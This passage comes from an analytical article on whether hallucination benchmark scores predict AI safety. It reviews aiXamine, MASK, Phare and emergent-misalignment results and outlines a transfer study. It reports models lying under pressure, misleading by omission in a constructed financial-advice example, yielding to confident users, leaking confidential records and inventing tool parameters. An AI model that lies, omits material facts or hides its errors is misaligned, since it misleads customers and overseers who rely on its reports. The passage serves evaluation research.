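| Gemma 3 1B | 46.4 | 93.8 | 96.3 | 29.8 |
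| Gemma 3 4B | 74.2 | 91.4 | 99.6 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.7 | 84.4 | 99.6 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.6 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 25.4 |

Larger models made fewer factual errors but complied with more harmful requests. On a separate set of prompts, the largest model often began with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. The exact safety figures are uncertain because an appendix that compares two graders puts Gemma 3 27B at 13.5% instead of 85.5%, but both figures are below the smallest model's score.

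Gemini 3 is an even clearer case, ranking second of 24 on hallucination but second to last on refusing harmful requests, at 55.5%. In the published scores for all 24 models, the rank correlation between avoiding factual errors and refusing harmful requests is −0.16, and between avoiding factual errors and answering harmless requests it is −0.02. With so few models, neither differs reliably from zero. Avoiding factual errors correlates more strongly with protecting personal information, at 0.44, but no model protected that information more than 53.9% of the time. Most models leaked it when someone asked for a harmless-sounding paraphrase of a confidential record.

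### The closest thing to a link

One result from the larger comparison in *aiXamine* seems to favour hallucination scores. Across all the models tested, the combined hallucination score had a correlation of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.81) with code security, which measures whether a model writes programs without exploitable flaws. Writing secure code is a different task from answering questions, so this is evidence that a hallucination score can predict performance outside its own domain.

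Deniz and colleagues attribute the pattern to improvements in core abilities, which is the obvious explanation. Their models range from under one billion parameters to the leading commercial systems, and a very weak model will do badly at almost everything. Among the top 20 models, the rank correlation is only about 0.20. This drop is somewhat exaggerated, because selecting models by their overall score tends to weaken the correlations between its parts. But a bank is choosing among strong models, so the relationship within that group matters more to it than the difference between strong and weak models.

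In aiXamine, privacy scores were almost unrelated to scores in most other areas, including hallucination. GPT-5-mini, which was listed as GPT-5, scored higher than GPT-4o on hallucination (83.9 versus 77.5) but lower on privacy (69.4 versus 91.1). A bank that upgraded because of the better hallucination score could have made its customers' data less safe.

Organisations disagree on whether hallucination tests belong with safety or capability. aiXamine puts hallucination under safety and reliability. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its general Intelligence Index. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy counts for 10% of the total and the hallucination rate for another 5%. Any correlation between AA-Omniscience and the index is therefore partly due to the index including AA-Omniscience.

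### Do the tests capture honesty?

A model can make a false claim because it is mistaken or because it is lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the model believes is false and makes intending someone to accept it. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the world, and honest if its statements match its beliefs.

Suppose a retired customer asks a model about shares in a company that must repay $1.1 billion of debt next year, and the model has the company's annual report. Its answer could fall into any of four cells.

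| | The model is sincere | The model is trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim is supported | "The dividend was $0.80, and $1.1 billion of debt is due next year." | "The dividend was $0.80 and revenue grew 5%." It leaves out the debt so that the customer will buy. |
| One claim is false | "The debt is due in three years." It has misread the table. | "No debt is due next year." It has read the table correctly. |

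A faithfulness test passes both answers in the top row, including the one designed to deceive. It fails both in the bottom row but does not distinguish the sincere mistake from the lie. The mistake and the lie do the same damage to a customer who believes them, but they need different remedies. Better search or more careful reading might fix the mistake, but a model that lies may do so more skilfully as its reading improves.

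MASK tests for the lie in the bottom right cell. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The evaluator first gives the model a realistic task, such as writing a press statement, that creates a reason to misstate the fact. The evaluator then asks about the fact three times in neutral terms, in separate prompts. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent. A grader identifies the position each response takes on the fact, and a program compares the position under pressure with the neutral one. If they differ, the model has lied. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs go into separate categories.

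"Belief" here means only an answer the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure, so the test does not require a theory of machine minds. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time.

The paper tested 30 models and lists lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

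Part of that second correlation may come from the way MASK computes honesty. A model without a consistent belief cannot lie, and the score counts every example without a lie as a success. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on half of the facts and lies on 60% of those, for an overall lying rate of 30%. A larger model that has beliefs on 90% of the facts and lies on half of those has a rate of 45%. The larger model looks less honest, although it lies less often when it has a belief. In some tasks, the model also writes on another person's behalf, so the rate combines deceiving the user with helping the user deceive others. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

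Even with these weaknesses, MASK makes it hard to treat accuracy as a measure of honesty, because the two moved in opposite directions. But it doesn't fill the gap for financial advice. MASK excludes lies of omission by design, so the misleading answer in the top right cell would pass. It also excludes subjective and widely debated questions, which are the ones advisers disagree on.

Much milder pressure than an instruction to write a press statement can also make a model less accurate. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models and varied how sure the user sounded about a false claim. Ten of the models were significantly worse at rejecting the claim when the user sounded confident, and their accuracy fell by up to 15%. Instructions to answer briefly had a similar effect on 11 models, whose accuracy fell by up to 20% on questions based on misinformation. *Phare*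 does not show whether the models had the correct information and gave way, or treated the user's confidence as evidence. In either case, a test with neutral questions would overstate how well a model corrects a customer who is sure of a mistaken tax rule.

### How developers report these tests

Developers have sometimes presented accuracy as honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give accurate and factual information. A model could score higher on such a test just by learning more.

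Anthropic's more recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include factual questions, false premises and missing attachments among their honesty tests. These tests differ in how directly they measure honesty. A wrong answer to a factual question may be a sincere error. A false premise, such as a question about a tax allowance that never existed, tests whether the model will contradict the user. A missing attachment gives the model the clearest evidence that it can't do the task, because there is no file in the prompt. If it summarises the file anyway, a lack of knowledge about the world doesn't explain the error. But the model may have failed to notice that the file was missing, so the test doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

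Some hallucinations can reasonably be counted as dishonest. When a model gives a precise birthday without any knowledge of the date, its answer implies confidence that the model lacks. MASK would record no belief and therefore no lie, but most people would not call the answer honest. Tests that reward abstention come closer to measuring this fault than accuracy does. OpenAI's 52.5% fall in hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts, however, could come from more knowledge, more caution or shorter answers.

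### What training on risky advice shows

Some evidence does connect bad advice with bad behaviour in general. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained language models on examples of risky financial advice. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with money. Training on bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports had similar effects.

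The result is a good reason to check training data for reckless advice, but it doesn't show that a hallucination benchmark can predict misbehaviour. The experiment changed the models and observed the effect, whereas a benchmark compares models that also differ in many other ways. A model that gives sound financial advice may still behave badly elsewhere, since models can become unsafe in many ways without being trained on bad advice.

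Risky advice can also be free of false claims, so a test that checks individual facts could miss it. A useful next step would be to give the deliberately damaged models a standard hallucination test. If they scored about the same as before the training, the test would have missed a broad change for the worse.

Hallucination can cause harm more directly when a model acts on its own errors. Phare includes requests for the model to use a software tool, some of which omit a detail that the tool needs. Omitting a detail reduced accuracy more than any other change, because models tended to invent what was missing. In a banking app, an invented account number could send money to the wrong person. Invented details are therefore a safety problem in their own right, but testing for them still doesn't show how a model would respond to a request to help with fraud.

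### What a transfer study would need

To find out whether a hallucination score in finance predicts safety elsewhere, researchers would need to compare models of equal capability. With enough models, they can do this statistically. Let $H$ be the hallucination score, with higher values better, $S$ the safety score in the other domain and $C$ a capability score. The partial correlation estimates how closely $H$ and $S$ are related once the linear effect of capability has been removed from both:

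$$r_{HS\cdot C} = \frac{r_{HS} - r_{HC}\,r_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HC}^2)(1-r_{SC}^2)}}$$

The published correlation of 0.73 between hallucination and code security could be almost entirely due to capability, or only partly. If each score had a correlation of 0.85 with capability, the partial correlation after controlling for capability would be only 0.03, so capability would explain nearly all of the link. If each had a correlation of 0.6 with capability, the partial correlation would be 0.58, and the hallucination score would add a lot of information about code security beyond what the capability score provides. The capability score must exclude hallucination tests, or controlling for it would remove part of the effect that the study is meant to measure.

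The study would also need many models. A partial correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.63 with 24 models, and about 0.13 to 0.45 with 121. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because models from one family share much of their training. For example, the five Qwen3.5 models in SSP-Bench all refused between 98% and 99.1% of the harmful requests, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

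Another approach is to train several versions of the same base model in different ways. aiXamine includes a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 45.8 on hallucination, compared with 62.0 for the original, and 2.6 on resisting misleading changes to a prompt, compared with 56.9. Both scores fell, but the training may well have damaged general ability too. Researchers would need versions with similar capability but different hallucination rates, which they could produce by rewarding abstention to different degrees.

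The outcome in the other domain should measure one kind of behaviour. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil found that an older safety score averaged seven tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with two tests of whether their output contains harmful language. The combined ranking had a tau of −0.016 with their new refusal test, but the seven refusal tests alone had a tau of 0.670. A study that used the combined score as its outcome could miss a real relationship.

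Different graders should score the two domains, because a single grader that favours one model's style could raise both of that model's scores and create a false correlation between the domains. The outcomes should also resemble real decisions as closely as possible. Researchers could score models on annual reports, record which ones they expect to behave better, and then test them as assistants in a simulated clinic, counting how often each model reveals a patient's record, follows an unsafe instruction or conceals its own mistake.
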